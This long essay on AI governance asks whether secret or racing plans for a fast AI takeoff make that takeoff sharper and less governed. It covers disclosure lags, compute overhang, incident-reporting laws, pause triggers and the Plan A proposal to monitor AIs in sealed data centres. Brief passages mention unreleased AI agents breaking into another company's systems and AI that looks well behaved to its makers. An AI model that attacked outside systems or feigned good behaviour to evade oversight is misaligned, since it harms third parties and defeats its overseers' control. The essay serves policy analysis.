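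Senators may react differently from survey respondents, so real cases matter too. The clearest evidence would come from a company that changed how much it disclosed while keeping its policy and profits the same. If Anthropic reported its next incident to the government within days and the same officials trusted it more, that would mean secrecy had been a large part of the problem. If they still distrusted it, its commercial position and politics would be the more likely causes.

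A planner can publish the plan without waiting for such a case, leaving out only details that would help someone build or misuse a dangerous AI. They can then ask critics who have no money at stake what they still object to. Some will object to the plan's aims, and publishing it won't change their minds. Others may say they would accept the plan if somebody else controlled it, and the planner can then decide whether to give up control.

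## Testing whether the plan would make takeoff sharper and less governed

A strategy that prepares for a fast takeoff can change the takeoff itself, possibly in four ways. Racing may shift effort into automating AI research, which would shorten takeoff. Secrecy may make steady progress look like a sudden jump to outsiders. A developer that skips commercial products may deprive everyone else of early warnings. People who believe there is no time may not try to build the laws, inspectorates and treaties that a slower takeoff would leave time for.

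Only racing makes AI improve faster. The other three don't change the pace, or even slow it, but they give other people less chance to respond. So a secret plan could leave the takeoff less governed even if its proponent is right that it won't speed up research.

### Racing to automate research

AI is already speeding up AI research in at least one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on a broad capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

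This doesn't show that racing is responsible, because a developer with no rivals would also want cheap research labour. The evidence that competition adds to the effort is mostly theoretical. In Gan's model, laboratories do much more capability research when they race than under a common rule, but Gan set the strength of the contest to produce a chosen level of racing.

A defender of the plan can object that the speed of takeoff depends on the technology and not on anyone's beliefs. Yudkowsky holds a strong version of this view. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he argued that even a smooth technical process can have abrupt effects, as when the first nuclear reactor went from almost sustaining a chain reaction to sustaining one within an hour.

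The growth equation used earlier, $dA/dt = kA^r$, helps to separate what beliefs can change from what they can't. The time AI takes to get from capability $A_1$ to capability $A_2$ is

$$t = \frac{1}{k}\int_{A_1}^{A_2} \frac{dA}{A^r}.$$

The exponent $r$ describes how research responds to better AI, and neither rhetoric nor funding changes it, while $k$ includes the money, people and computers that developers put in. Doubling $k$ halves the time, whatever $r$ is, so an 18-month takeoff would take nine months. Racing can therefore shorten a takeoff that was coming anyway, though it can't cause an explosion that the technology doesn't allow. But doubling $k$ would probably take much more than twice the effort, because researchers duplicate each other's work. And if each round of self-improvement has a minimum length, as Ord expects, extra effort can't shorten a round below that minimum.

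To test whether racing has an effect, an evaluator would need to know what share of its computing power and staff time each laboratory devotes to automating research each month, and when its rivals release models. If the share jumps after a rival's release and falls when competition eases, racing is part of the cause. If it rises steadily in every laboratory, whether ahead or behind, falling cost is the better explanation. The comparison must use the same measure of progress for every laboratory. METR's estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

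### Progress that outsiders see late

The effect of secrecy is easier to calculate. If abilities double every 3.6 months, as METR found for time horizons, a developer that holds each model back for $L$ months has models $2^{L/3.6}$ times as capable as those outsiders see. The last column shows this factor if the doubling time halved.

| Lag before release | Hidden gain, doubling every 3.6 months | Hidden gain, doubling every 1.8 months |
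|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 9 months | 5.7-fold | 32-fold |

This is only an illustration, because the 3.6-month figure comes from public models on mostly software tasks, and internal models may improve faster or slower.

A constant lag doesn't produce a jump by itself, because if every model comes out nine months late, outsiders see the same smooth curve nine months late. A jump appears when releases become rare or when a hidden model becomes known all at once. If a company releases a model every month, outsiders see steps of about 1.2-fold, but if it releases one every nine months, they see steps of 5.7-fold.

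The lag also leaves others less time to respond. Suppose takeoff lasts 18 months inside the company and outsiders learn of each stage nine months late. If the finished AI affects the world immediately, outsiders get nine months' notice instead of 18, even though the AI improved no faster than it would have in public.

In a small example from Anthropic's own reporting, the company told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement may well have been accurate, but someone who read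 only that would have pictured a smaller speedup than METR saw in the private report.

One legitimate reason for secrecy is that it can slow other developers. Anthropic described its redactions from METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the redactions did that, they slowed the field but also left outsiders less able to judge how fast it was moving. A developer can get the first effect without the second by publishing a model's scores and withholding the methods behind them.

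Companies also have reasons to disclose what their unreleased models can do. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of 20 interviewed researchers who gave a clear view on whether laboratories would release AI able to do AI research, half expected them to keep it internal and only 20% expected a public release. But some interviewees also pointed to commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes an example of such boasting, in which an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open for more than 150 years, that came from an unreleased version of Claude. The public immediately learned what the model could do in mathematics, but nobody outside the company could test its other abilities.

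Recording four dates for every major model would settle most of this question: when training finished, when staff began to use the model, when outsiders first heard of its abilities, and when the company released it. The mechanism is at work if the gap between staff first using a model and outsiders first hearing of its abilities widens as models get better at research. Existing public comparisons can't show whether this gap is widening. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, but it can compare only models that outsiders can test.

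### Skipping products

Some developers plan to release nothing until they have built superintelligence. When Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, he said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. Having no customers frees a company from commercial pressure to rush a release, but it also means the public has no chance to learn from weaker versions. In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually, because people find powerful AI hard to imagine until they see it.

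*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* adds that public use puts some pressure on companies to fix problems, which internal use doesn't. It also points out that internal AI comes before released AI in development. A company's private choices about how to use its best model determine what the public gets and when.

The main objection is that selling products speeds up AI development, because the revenue buys more computers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. Investors can replace some of this revenue. Safe Superintelligence raised about $3 billion in its first year without selling anything, but few companies could fund the largest data centres that way for long.

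The objection is right about the pace, but a faster takeoff can still leave outsiders more time to respond. Suppose a developer with products completes takeoff in 16 months, all of it visible to outsiders, while one without products takes 24 months and shows nothing until month 18. Outsiders have 16 months to respond in the first case and six in the second. Skipping products would give them more time only if sales cut the takeoff to less than six months. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that products also make takeoff begin sooner, which would give the world less time to prepare.

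Yudkowsky is more doubtful, because he thinks people will learn the wrong lesson from early products. An AI that understands part of its situation and avoids behaviour its makers would dislike will look well behaved, and they will be pleased with it. He also expected governments to respond to strange new AI at their usual pace, much as they did to Covid. Events after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 give this some support. The release drew officials' attention to AI everywhere, but it also set off a rush of investment. In Washington, some of the new attention went into thinking about how to beat China.

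Warnings also come from unreleased models, which Mills notes were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety events, including the break-in at Hugging Face. The public learned of that break-in because the agents attacked another company's computers. If they had stayed inside OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI could have chosen what to disclose.

A useful test would be to list dangerous abilities and failures, and record how outsiders learned of each one (from a product, an accident, an outside evaluator or the company's own report) and how long governments then took to act. If few warnings come from products, or if officials respond no faster to those than to other warnings, skipping products does less damage than critics think, provided that evaluators have access.

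### Institutions nobody builds

Lack of time is a good reason not to set up a new agency only if the planner is nearly certain that takeoff will come before the agency could open. Suppose an inspectorate takes two years to build and is worth ten times its cost if takeoff starts later than that. If the chance of a later start is 30%, building the inspectorate returns three times its cost on average. The chance would have to fall below 10% before skipping it made sense. If everyone skips it and takeoff comes in six years, the world will face takeoff without inspectors because of a mistaken forecast.

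American policy gives this mechanism only mixed support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, describes how the ideas of short timelines, fast takeoff and decisive strategic advantage became popular in Washington after ChatGPT. Together they implied that America had to stop China from reaching AGI first, and policy came to centre on denying China advanced chips. The administration that took up these ideas did introduce new measures, including export controls and a requirement that developers report safety information. But it put much of its effort into slowing a rival, and expecting a fast takeoff favours that kind of measure over slower ones such as treaties.

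Talk of a race was enough to justify removing AI rules under Donald Trump, whose advisers largely rejected the idea of a fast takeoff. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts that Trump withdrew the reporting requirement as one of his first acts in office, ordered officials to change policies that might inhibit AI development, and six months later published an action plan called "Winning the Race". Yet Sriram Krishnan, one of his AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. In 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had already told Californians that a safety-testing bill would let China take the lead.

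Some of the people who expect the shortest takeoffs, including Kokotajlo and Amodei, also work hardest on institutions. Amodei proposes outside testing and legal powers to block risky training. Researchers could test whether expecting a short takeoff discourages institution-building by asking officials and funders how long they expect takeoff to last, then comparing their answers with the share of their budgets that goes to projects needing more than two years. Records of projects cancelled on the stated grounds that AI would arrive first would also help.

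### Whether talk of a race creates one

Hanson warned in 2008 that total war can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made the related argument that talk of an AI race creates dangers beyond those of an actual race. They accepted that the talk reflected some real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing that it wanted to lead. But they feared that it would encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, so they looked for ways to describe AI development that would favour cooperation.

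Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* argues that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction and in important ways remains one (quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). A race needs two competitors trying to win, and he thinks the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

Transformer's article supports this with examples. According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and Beijing hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one programme. The article summarises research its writer did with Ó hÉigeartaigh,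 so it isn't independent confirmation of his view.

Talk can start a race only between states that would hold back if they trusted each other, because it can't change the choice of a state that would race whatever it expected its rival to do. In the version of Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma where mutual restraint is worth 3, a state holds back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If American speeches lower a Chinese official's estimate of the chance that the US will hold back from 60% to 40%, China's best choice changes from restraint to racing. American officials can then point to China's programme as proof that they were right.

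The best direct evidence that this happens is one anecdote. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference in 2025 when the American action plan came out. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Talk of a race can have the same effect inside companies. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, wrote in Time in 2023 that calling AI an arms race strengthens the case for researchers and investors to pursue their own interests. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she argues that the word "race" hides the prior question of whether going fast is good even for the person doing it.

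Ngo made this charge against AI safety itself in a 2026 critique of AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's optimistic scenario built around a verified deal between America and China. The project paid him to write the critique. He objects that the scenario treats racing as the default and makes mutual restraint look naive. He expects AI to disrupt politics in both countries well before superintelligence, and thinks that leaders who fear for their position at home will want to be cautious. He also says the scenario accepts a sharp takeoff too readily. AI's test scores have risen sharply, but he thinks its effects on the world have been much smaller than anyone would have predicted from those scores ten years ago, and he sees no reason to assume that the gap will close.

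Kokotajlo replied that he was sympathetic to the other criticisms but not to that one. He has published forecasts since 2021. He overestimated AI's use in persuasion, but AI companies' revenue and AI's contribution to economic growth have exceeded his group's predictions. He added that using AI inside laboratories to speed up research is a real effect on the world and probably the most important kind. METR's findings at Anthropic support him on this. But a good record of forecasting AI doesn't show that America and China will race, so his reply doesn't answer the charge about self-fulfilling talk. Ngo's expectation that domestic trouble will make leaders cautious is also only a forecast, and a frightened government might instead race in order to control the technology at home.

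The order of events in China would be better evidence. If China funds AGI and centralizes control of computing power after American announcements, the announcements are probably a cause. If it does so after technical advances instead, Chinese leaders are reacting to AI itself.

### Earlier races

Ngo compares today's planners to John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory. Von Neumann is said to have favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a nuclear arsenal. The evidence is largely second-hand, though his wife and daughter both believed it. As in a fast-takeoff argument, he reasoned that conflict was coming, the time to act was running out, and waiting could only make things worse. America didn't attack, and the two powers never fought each other directly. This doesn't prove he misjudged the risk, because they came close to war in the 1962 Cuban missile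 crisis, but a preventive war would have guaranteed the catastrophe he feared.

Haydn Belfield's 2022 essay *Are You Really in a Race?* tells two more stories about clever, well-meaning people who were mistaken. The first is about the physicist Leo Szilárd, who feared a German atomic bomb and in 1939 helped write the letter from Einstein that alerted President Roosevelt. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) partly attributes America's later use of such a risky technology to the same fear. But Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, the year the Manhattan Project began. In July 1945 Szilárd organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering clear terms. About 70 scientists signed it, but it changed nothing. By then the project had its own momentum, and its secrecy had helped alert the Soviet Union, which did race.

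Szilárd's fear was reasonable in 1939, since German chemists had just discovered fission. The failure came later, when almost nobody checked whether Germany was still a rival or arranged for the project to slow down if it wasn't.

Belfield's other subject is Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation before he leaked the Pentagon Papers. In the late 1950s he and his colleagues believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, a fear that Khrushchev's boasts had helped to create. Ellsberg and another young analyst didn't join RAND's pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect. By Ellsberg's account, the head of America's Strategic Air Command put the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles at about 1,000 in August 1961. Intelligence the next month showed four, when America had about 40. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles,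 and the Soviet Union expanded its arsenal until it caught up. Historians give several reasons for the Soviet expansion, including humiliation over Cuba.

Belfield picked these cases because the race was illusory, so they can't show how often races are illusory. The hydrogen bomb race was real. In 1949 Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers recommended that America not build the bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet one, later wrote that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a weakness and gone ahead. A practical rule from all of these cases is to write down what evidence would show that the rival isn't racing, pay someone to look for it, and decide beforehand what to drop from the plan if they find it.

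### Stored-up computing power

Slowing down has its own version of the problem. If developers stop training larger models but factories keep making chips, computing power piles up, and the first models after the pause can be far larger than the last ones before it. Specialists call this a compute overhang. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold a year, and a pause lasts two years. Developers then have 16 times as much to use. If researchers also keep finding better algorithms that cut the computing power needed to a third each year, the effective increase is

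$$4^2 \times 3^2 = 144\text{-fold},$$

and it arrives in one step instead of over two years. A pause meant to make takeoff safer could make it sharper.

The jump would be smaller if chip buyers ordered less, as they probably would if they couldn't train new models. Growth of twofold a year instead of fourfold would cut the jump to 36-fold. The agreement could also limit how fast training runs grow after the pause, though anyone who cheated would gain more from a bigger stock of idle chips.

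Even the full 144-fold jump only brings the world to where uninterrupted progress would have taken it by the same date, or short of that if AI had been speeding up the research. The pause gives safety researchers and legislators two more years before the more capable models exist, but they lose two years of experience with the models in between. Which matters more depends on how much safety work requires studying those models and on whether governments would use the time.

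Nobody has tested at scale whether slowing AI training leads to a jump when the slowdown ends. Anthropic's six-week delay to training would have built up only about 17% of extra computing power, assuming fourfold growth a year. To test a longer slowdown, inspectors would have to track the ratio of installed computing power to the amount used in the largest training run, and compare the first model trained after the slowdown with the trend before it.

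## Weighing the case for preparing anyway, and revising the plan

A plan may be worth carrying out even if it risks making takeoff sharper. Its defenders can argue that even a moderate chance of a fast takeoff justifies preparing now, because it will be too late to prepare once one starts.

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make this case at length in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. If the same compression had begun in 1925, they write, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

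Institutions don't speed up along with technology. American regulators held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law required at least 15 days' public notice. In a ten-week takeoff, that notice alone would take up a fifth of the time. Treaties take years to negotiate, and some are possible only before anyone knows who will build superintelligence first, because a country that has already won has little reason to sign. Before then, America and China might both agree that the winner will share power, since a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is worth more to a government than a 20% chance of all of them.

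MacAskill and Moorhouse add that little is lost if much of the preparation turns out to be unnecessary. They compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance when there is already smoke in the house. The comparison suits cheap measures, such as training officials to use AI, but not a secret crash programme, where much would be lost if takeoff is gradual. Racing to prepare for a fast takeoff could also help to cause one, whereas insuring a house doesn't usually make a fire more likely.

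### How much extra danger a plan can afford

Suppose a plan gains 10 units if takeoff is fast and costs 2 if it is gradual. With a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, its average value is

$$0.3 \times 10 - 0.7 \times 2 = 1.6.$$

The plan is worth carrying out even though it will probably prove unnecessary. On these figures, it is worthwhile if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 2/12, or 17%. As the insurance argument holds, a measure with the same gain and a downside of only 0.1 is worthwhile at any chance above 1%.

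Now suppose that a fast takeoff itself costs 40, which the plan reduces to 30, and that adopting the plan makes one more likely. Let $p$ be the chance of a fast takeoff without the plan, $d$ the amount by which the plan raises it, $G$ the plan's gain in a fast takeoff, $C$ its cost in a gradual one, and $L$ the loss from a fast takeoff. The plan's value is

$$V = pG - (1-p)C - d\,(L - G - C).$$

The last term is the harm from the fast takeoffs that the plan causes. In each of these cases the world loses $L$ instead of staying gradual, but it also gets the plan's gain $G$ and avoids the cost $C$. With the numbers above,

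$$V = 1.6 - 28d.$$

If the plan raises the chance by 5 percentage points, from 30% to 35%, its value falls to 0.2. A rise of 10 points turns the gain into a loss of 1.2. The plan breaks even if the rise is 1.6/28, or 5.7 points. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Value if the plan doesn't affect takeoff | Break-even rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 5.7 points |
| Chance of a fast takeoff is 20% | 0.4 | 1.4 points |
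| Chance of a fast takeoff is 50% | 4.0 | 14.3 points |
| Cost in a gradual takeoff is 0.5 | 2.65 | 9.0 points |
| Cost in a gradual takeoff is 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 points |
| Gain in a fast takeoff is 20 | 4.6 | 25.6 points |
| Loss from a fast takeoff is 100 | 1.6 | 1.8 points |

The last row is a little unfair to the plan, because a plan may prevent more harm when there is more harm to prevent. Suppose it always removes a quarter of the loss, as it does in the original example. If the loss is so large that nothing else matters, the break-even rise is

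$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.25}{0.75} = 0.10,$$

or 10 points. So even if a fast takeoff would kill everyone, that doesn't justify a plan that raises its chance from 30% to 45% and removes only a quarter of the harm.

A planner who is fairly sure that the plan is harmless still has to account for the chance that it isn't. If they think there is a 70% chance that it has no effect on takeoff and a 30% chance that it adds 20 points, they should use the average of 6 points, which is already slightly too much on the original figures.

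### Sorting the measures

Nobody has measured how much a given plan raises the chance of a fast takeoff, and a difference of a few percentage points would change the result of this calculation. But most plans combine several measures, and a planner can judge each one separately by asking what it would do in a gradual takeoff.

| Measure | Effect if takeoff is gradual | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
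| Protecting model weights | Stops thieves and spies | Now |
| Reporting serious incidents | Helps other developers avoid the same failure | Now |
| Outside testing of internal models | Finds errors that the company missed | Now |
| Technology for inspecting data centres | Makes later agreements possible | Build now, use once states agree |
| A coordinated slowdown | Delays useful products | Prepare, then wait for a trigger |
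| Emergency power to stop training runs | Invites misuse | Prepare, then wait for a trigger |
| Hiding capability levels from legislators | Leaves mistakes uncorrected | Never |
| An all-out sprint for the lead | Gives rivals a reason to sprint | Never |
| A laboratory's own plan to disable its rivals | Spreads fear and may start a conflict | Never |

A trigger doesn't make the last three safe, because rivals who learn that a laboratory intends to disable them if takeoff begins will react to the intention, as Critch argued about pivotal acts.

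Some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestions look doubtful by this test. To slow an intelligence explosion, they suggest that a leading power could build up a long lead and use it to work on safety, or that developers could make algorithmic progress now so that less remains for AI to discover suddenly. Either might smooth the takeoff. But rivals respond to a lead, and faster progress now brings powerful AI closer even if the takeoff is no smoother. Their proposal for compulsory testing before release has a better balance of risks, though they think it would probably need international agreement, because otherwise it could just help countries that don't test.

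### What the state laws do

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that consist mostly of measures worth having whether takeoff is fast or slow. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act gives them only 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in November. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first law in any state to do so.

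*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, describes the Californian approach as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and the government gains the power to check. This is sensible, since legislating too early can entrench bad rules and waiting too long leaves people exposed. The approach reduces the hazard of secrecy but does nothing directly about racing, because a company can meet all these duties while developing AI as fast as it can. Ziosi and colleagues say that California still needs better evaluation, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement.

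The deadlines also suit a gradual takeoff better than a fast one. A fifteen-day deadline is about a fifth of a ten-week takeoff, and the year between annual audits is about five times as long as the takeoff itself.

Reporting also depends on what counts as an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that legal uncertainty about the European duty may partly explain why OpenAI failed to report an incident in May 2026 that involved RubyGems, a software repository. American states could avoid some of this uncertainty by listing examples of reportable incidents, including failures that happen entirely inside a company.

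### What a trigger needs

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. At launch, 1,134 people had signed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted the means to slow down later and didn't call for a slowdown now.

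MacAskill and Moorhouse defend this kind of preparation. If takeoff is gradual, the world will have spent some money on inspection tools that it may want anyway. The letter addresses the hazard that nobody builds institutions in time, but the companies keep racing while they wait for the tools. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus that no company can slow down alone. The letter doesn't show that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, though, because players in a trust dilemma would also prefer joint restraint to a race.

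In September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the laboratories to immediately negotiate among themselves a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. The letter proposed the framework as a supplement to laws, which it said might not keep up with AI.

Neither request says when the slowdown should start. A rule for starting it can be very valuable, because it saves most of the cost if takeoff is gradual. Return to the plan that gains 10 or costs 2, and ignore its effect on takeoff. Suppose a warning sign appears in 90% of fast takeoffs and 10% of gradual ones, the planner acts only if it appears, and preparing costs 0.3 in every case. The plan is then worth

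$$0.3 \times 0.9 \times 10 - 0.7 \times 0.1 \times 2 - 0.3 = 2.26,$$

compared with 1.6 for acting immediately. But if the sign comes so late that acting does only half as much good, the value drops to 0.91. A trigger is therefore useful only if it leaves enough time to act.

A plan to prepare for a fast takeoff needs an observable sign to act on, a named person or body to decide, and an end date. The sign is hard to choose. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called on AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their own successors. But Amodei later pointed out that AI already helps to build its successors in many small ways, so no single moment marks the start.

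MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a numerical trigger, such as the point at which AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers, because otherwise each step may look too small to count. AI could reach that point soon. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude already led 26% of the company's research in August. If that share kept growing by the same number of percentage points each month as it had since February, it would reach 50% around February 2027. If it instead kept multiplying at the same rate, it would have passed 50% by October 2026. But leading research isn't quite the same as automating it, and the estimate is Anthropic's own, so an outside body has to define the measure and do the measuring before anyone relies on such a trigger.

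annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out a rule that avoids some of these problems. Before a company uses a new model internally for anything except safety testing, it must send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, and then wait a fixed number of days. The auditor can later check which model the company registered without ever holding a copy. The wait might begin at ten days and rise to 90, since some faults take longer to find in more capable models. It applies to any family of models with a version substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.

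The rule also lets the auditor make an exception when a model is already doing damage and the developer has a new one that could stop it. The auditor can release only that version of the new model early, and only for that purpose. The body that set the waiting period must then confirm or cancel the decision within a fixed time. The developer never decides, which avoids the pressure that Karnofsky felt under Anthropic's old policy.

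Each wait ends automatically, which protects developers from a temporary measure becoming a permanent ban. An emergency stop on all training would need an end date too. Someone must still judge whether a model is "substantially more capable" than the last, and a developer could try to avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait makes this harder, because the small improvements add up.

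### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei proposed a similar wait on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises his four other principles:

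- Developers assess the risks whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed testers can block internal training as well as releases.
- Outside evaluators work inside companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- Capability thresholds stop training or deployment until safety and security catch up.

A compulsory wait gives each round of self-improvement a minimum length. Ord's proof shows that this rules out a singularity for as long as everyone obeys, and with a 60-day wait only about six rounds fit into a year. But each round could still be large, and the wait delays progress toward artificial superintelligence (ASI) less than one might expect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and find that research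 continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei had written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year. If each day of waiting kept adding 2.1 days of delay, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The required wait would probably be longer, because the model already shows diminishing returns from longer waits. The proposal therefore depends on the agency's power to lengthen the wait.

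Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own, which in the same model delays superintelligence by 37 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure from investors. The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes six more generations of Claude before the company loses control and no progress during the waits, and still gets a delay of only 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

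Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies on behalf of the AI Futures Project that reducing the risks that far would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. Under this plan, if China seemed determined to race anyway, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

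Their disagreement is mostly about how long safety work will take. A domestic speed limit with long waits could provide much of the time needed if the work takes a year or two, but no domestic law could if it takes ten. Amodei's proposals would reduce hidden progress and the rush from one model to the next among American companies, but they leave the contest with China largely in place. He wants both cooperation with China on safety and strict export controls. His proposals may also never become law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic.

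### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's own proposal, Plan A, is far more ambitious. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends it through a detailed scenario. The group expects superintelligence around 2030 without the plan, but in the scenario the plan delays it until 2040. Although the group expects a fast takeoff, its plan relies on openness and agreement instead of secrecy and speed.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains how the plan would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America and China would agree to control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the power use of large data centres, expecting to find 98.5% of them. All these chips would go into licensed data centres where each country could inspect the other's work. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to finish.

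Both governments then set a common limit on how capable AI may become, and raise it together. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, at roughly the level of the best human minds. Companies keep those AIs in sealed data centres, where other AIs and people watch everything they do, and have them work on alignment. Nobody builds superintelligence until that work has succeeded.

Alexander also gives three reasons why the plan doesn't stop AI for good. Agreements don't last. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let someone train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide. And one country might be using the missing 1.5% of its chips for a secret project.

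The group estimates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, but this depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The hidden chips are one sixty-seventh of the country's total. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, as they have recently, the hidden chips could do within about four years what the whole stock can do today. That might not be enough for an intelligence explosion, but it is why the plan must also slow the spread of better algorithms. Under the plan, companies would also share their research openly, which conflicts with this goal because a cheat could use what they share.

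*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects responses from across the field. The journalist Timothy Lee found the scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to begin, because he doesn't think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Marius Hobbhahn first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right, but then decided that this reflected how hard the problem is. Soares doubts that the plan would work as written. He expects people to misuse AI's help with alignment and reach wrong answers, though he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades governments to shut down AI development completely.

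Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz counts among the forecasters behind the plan, argues that even a partial version would be useful because inspection and openness achieve a lot by themselves. This is an important advantage, since a plan that needs every part to succeed is unlikely to work. The chip tracking in Plan A, for example, could support many different agreements. Boaz Barak of OpenAI doesn't agree with everything in the plan, but he also praises its preference for sharing information and access over restricting AI to laboratories, governments and chosen partners.

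Others doubt the scenario's political assumptions. One reader asks why a government that had come to believe in superintelligence would leave it to private companies instead of taking them over, which would bring back the dangers of a single project. As the last section described, Ngo thinks the scenario makes racing look too natural.

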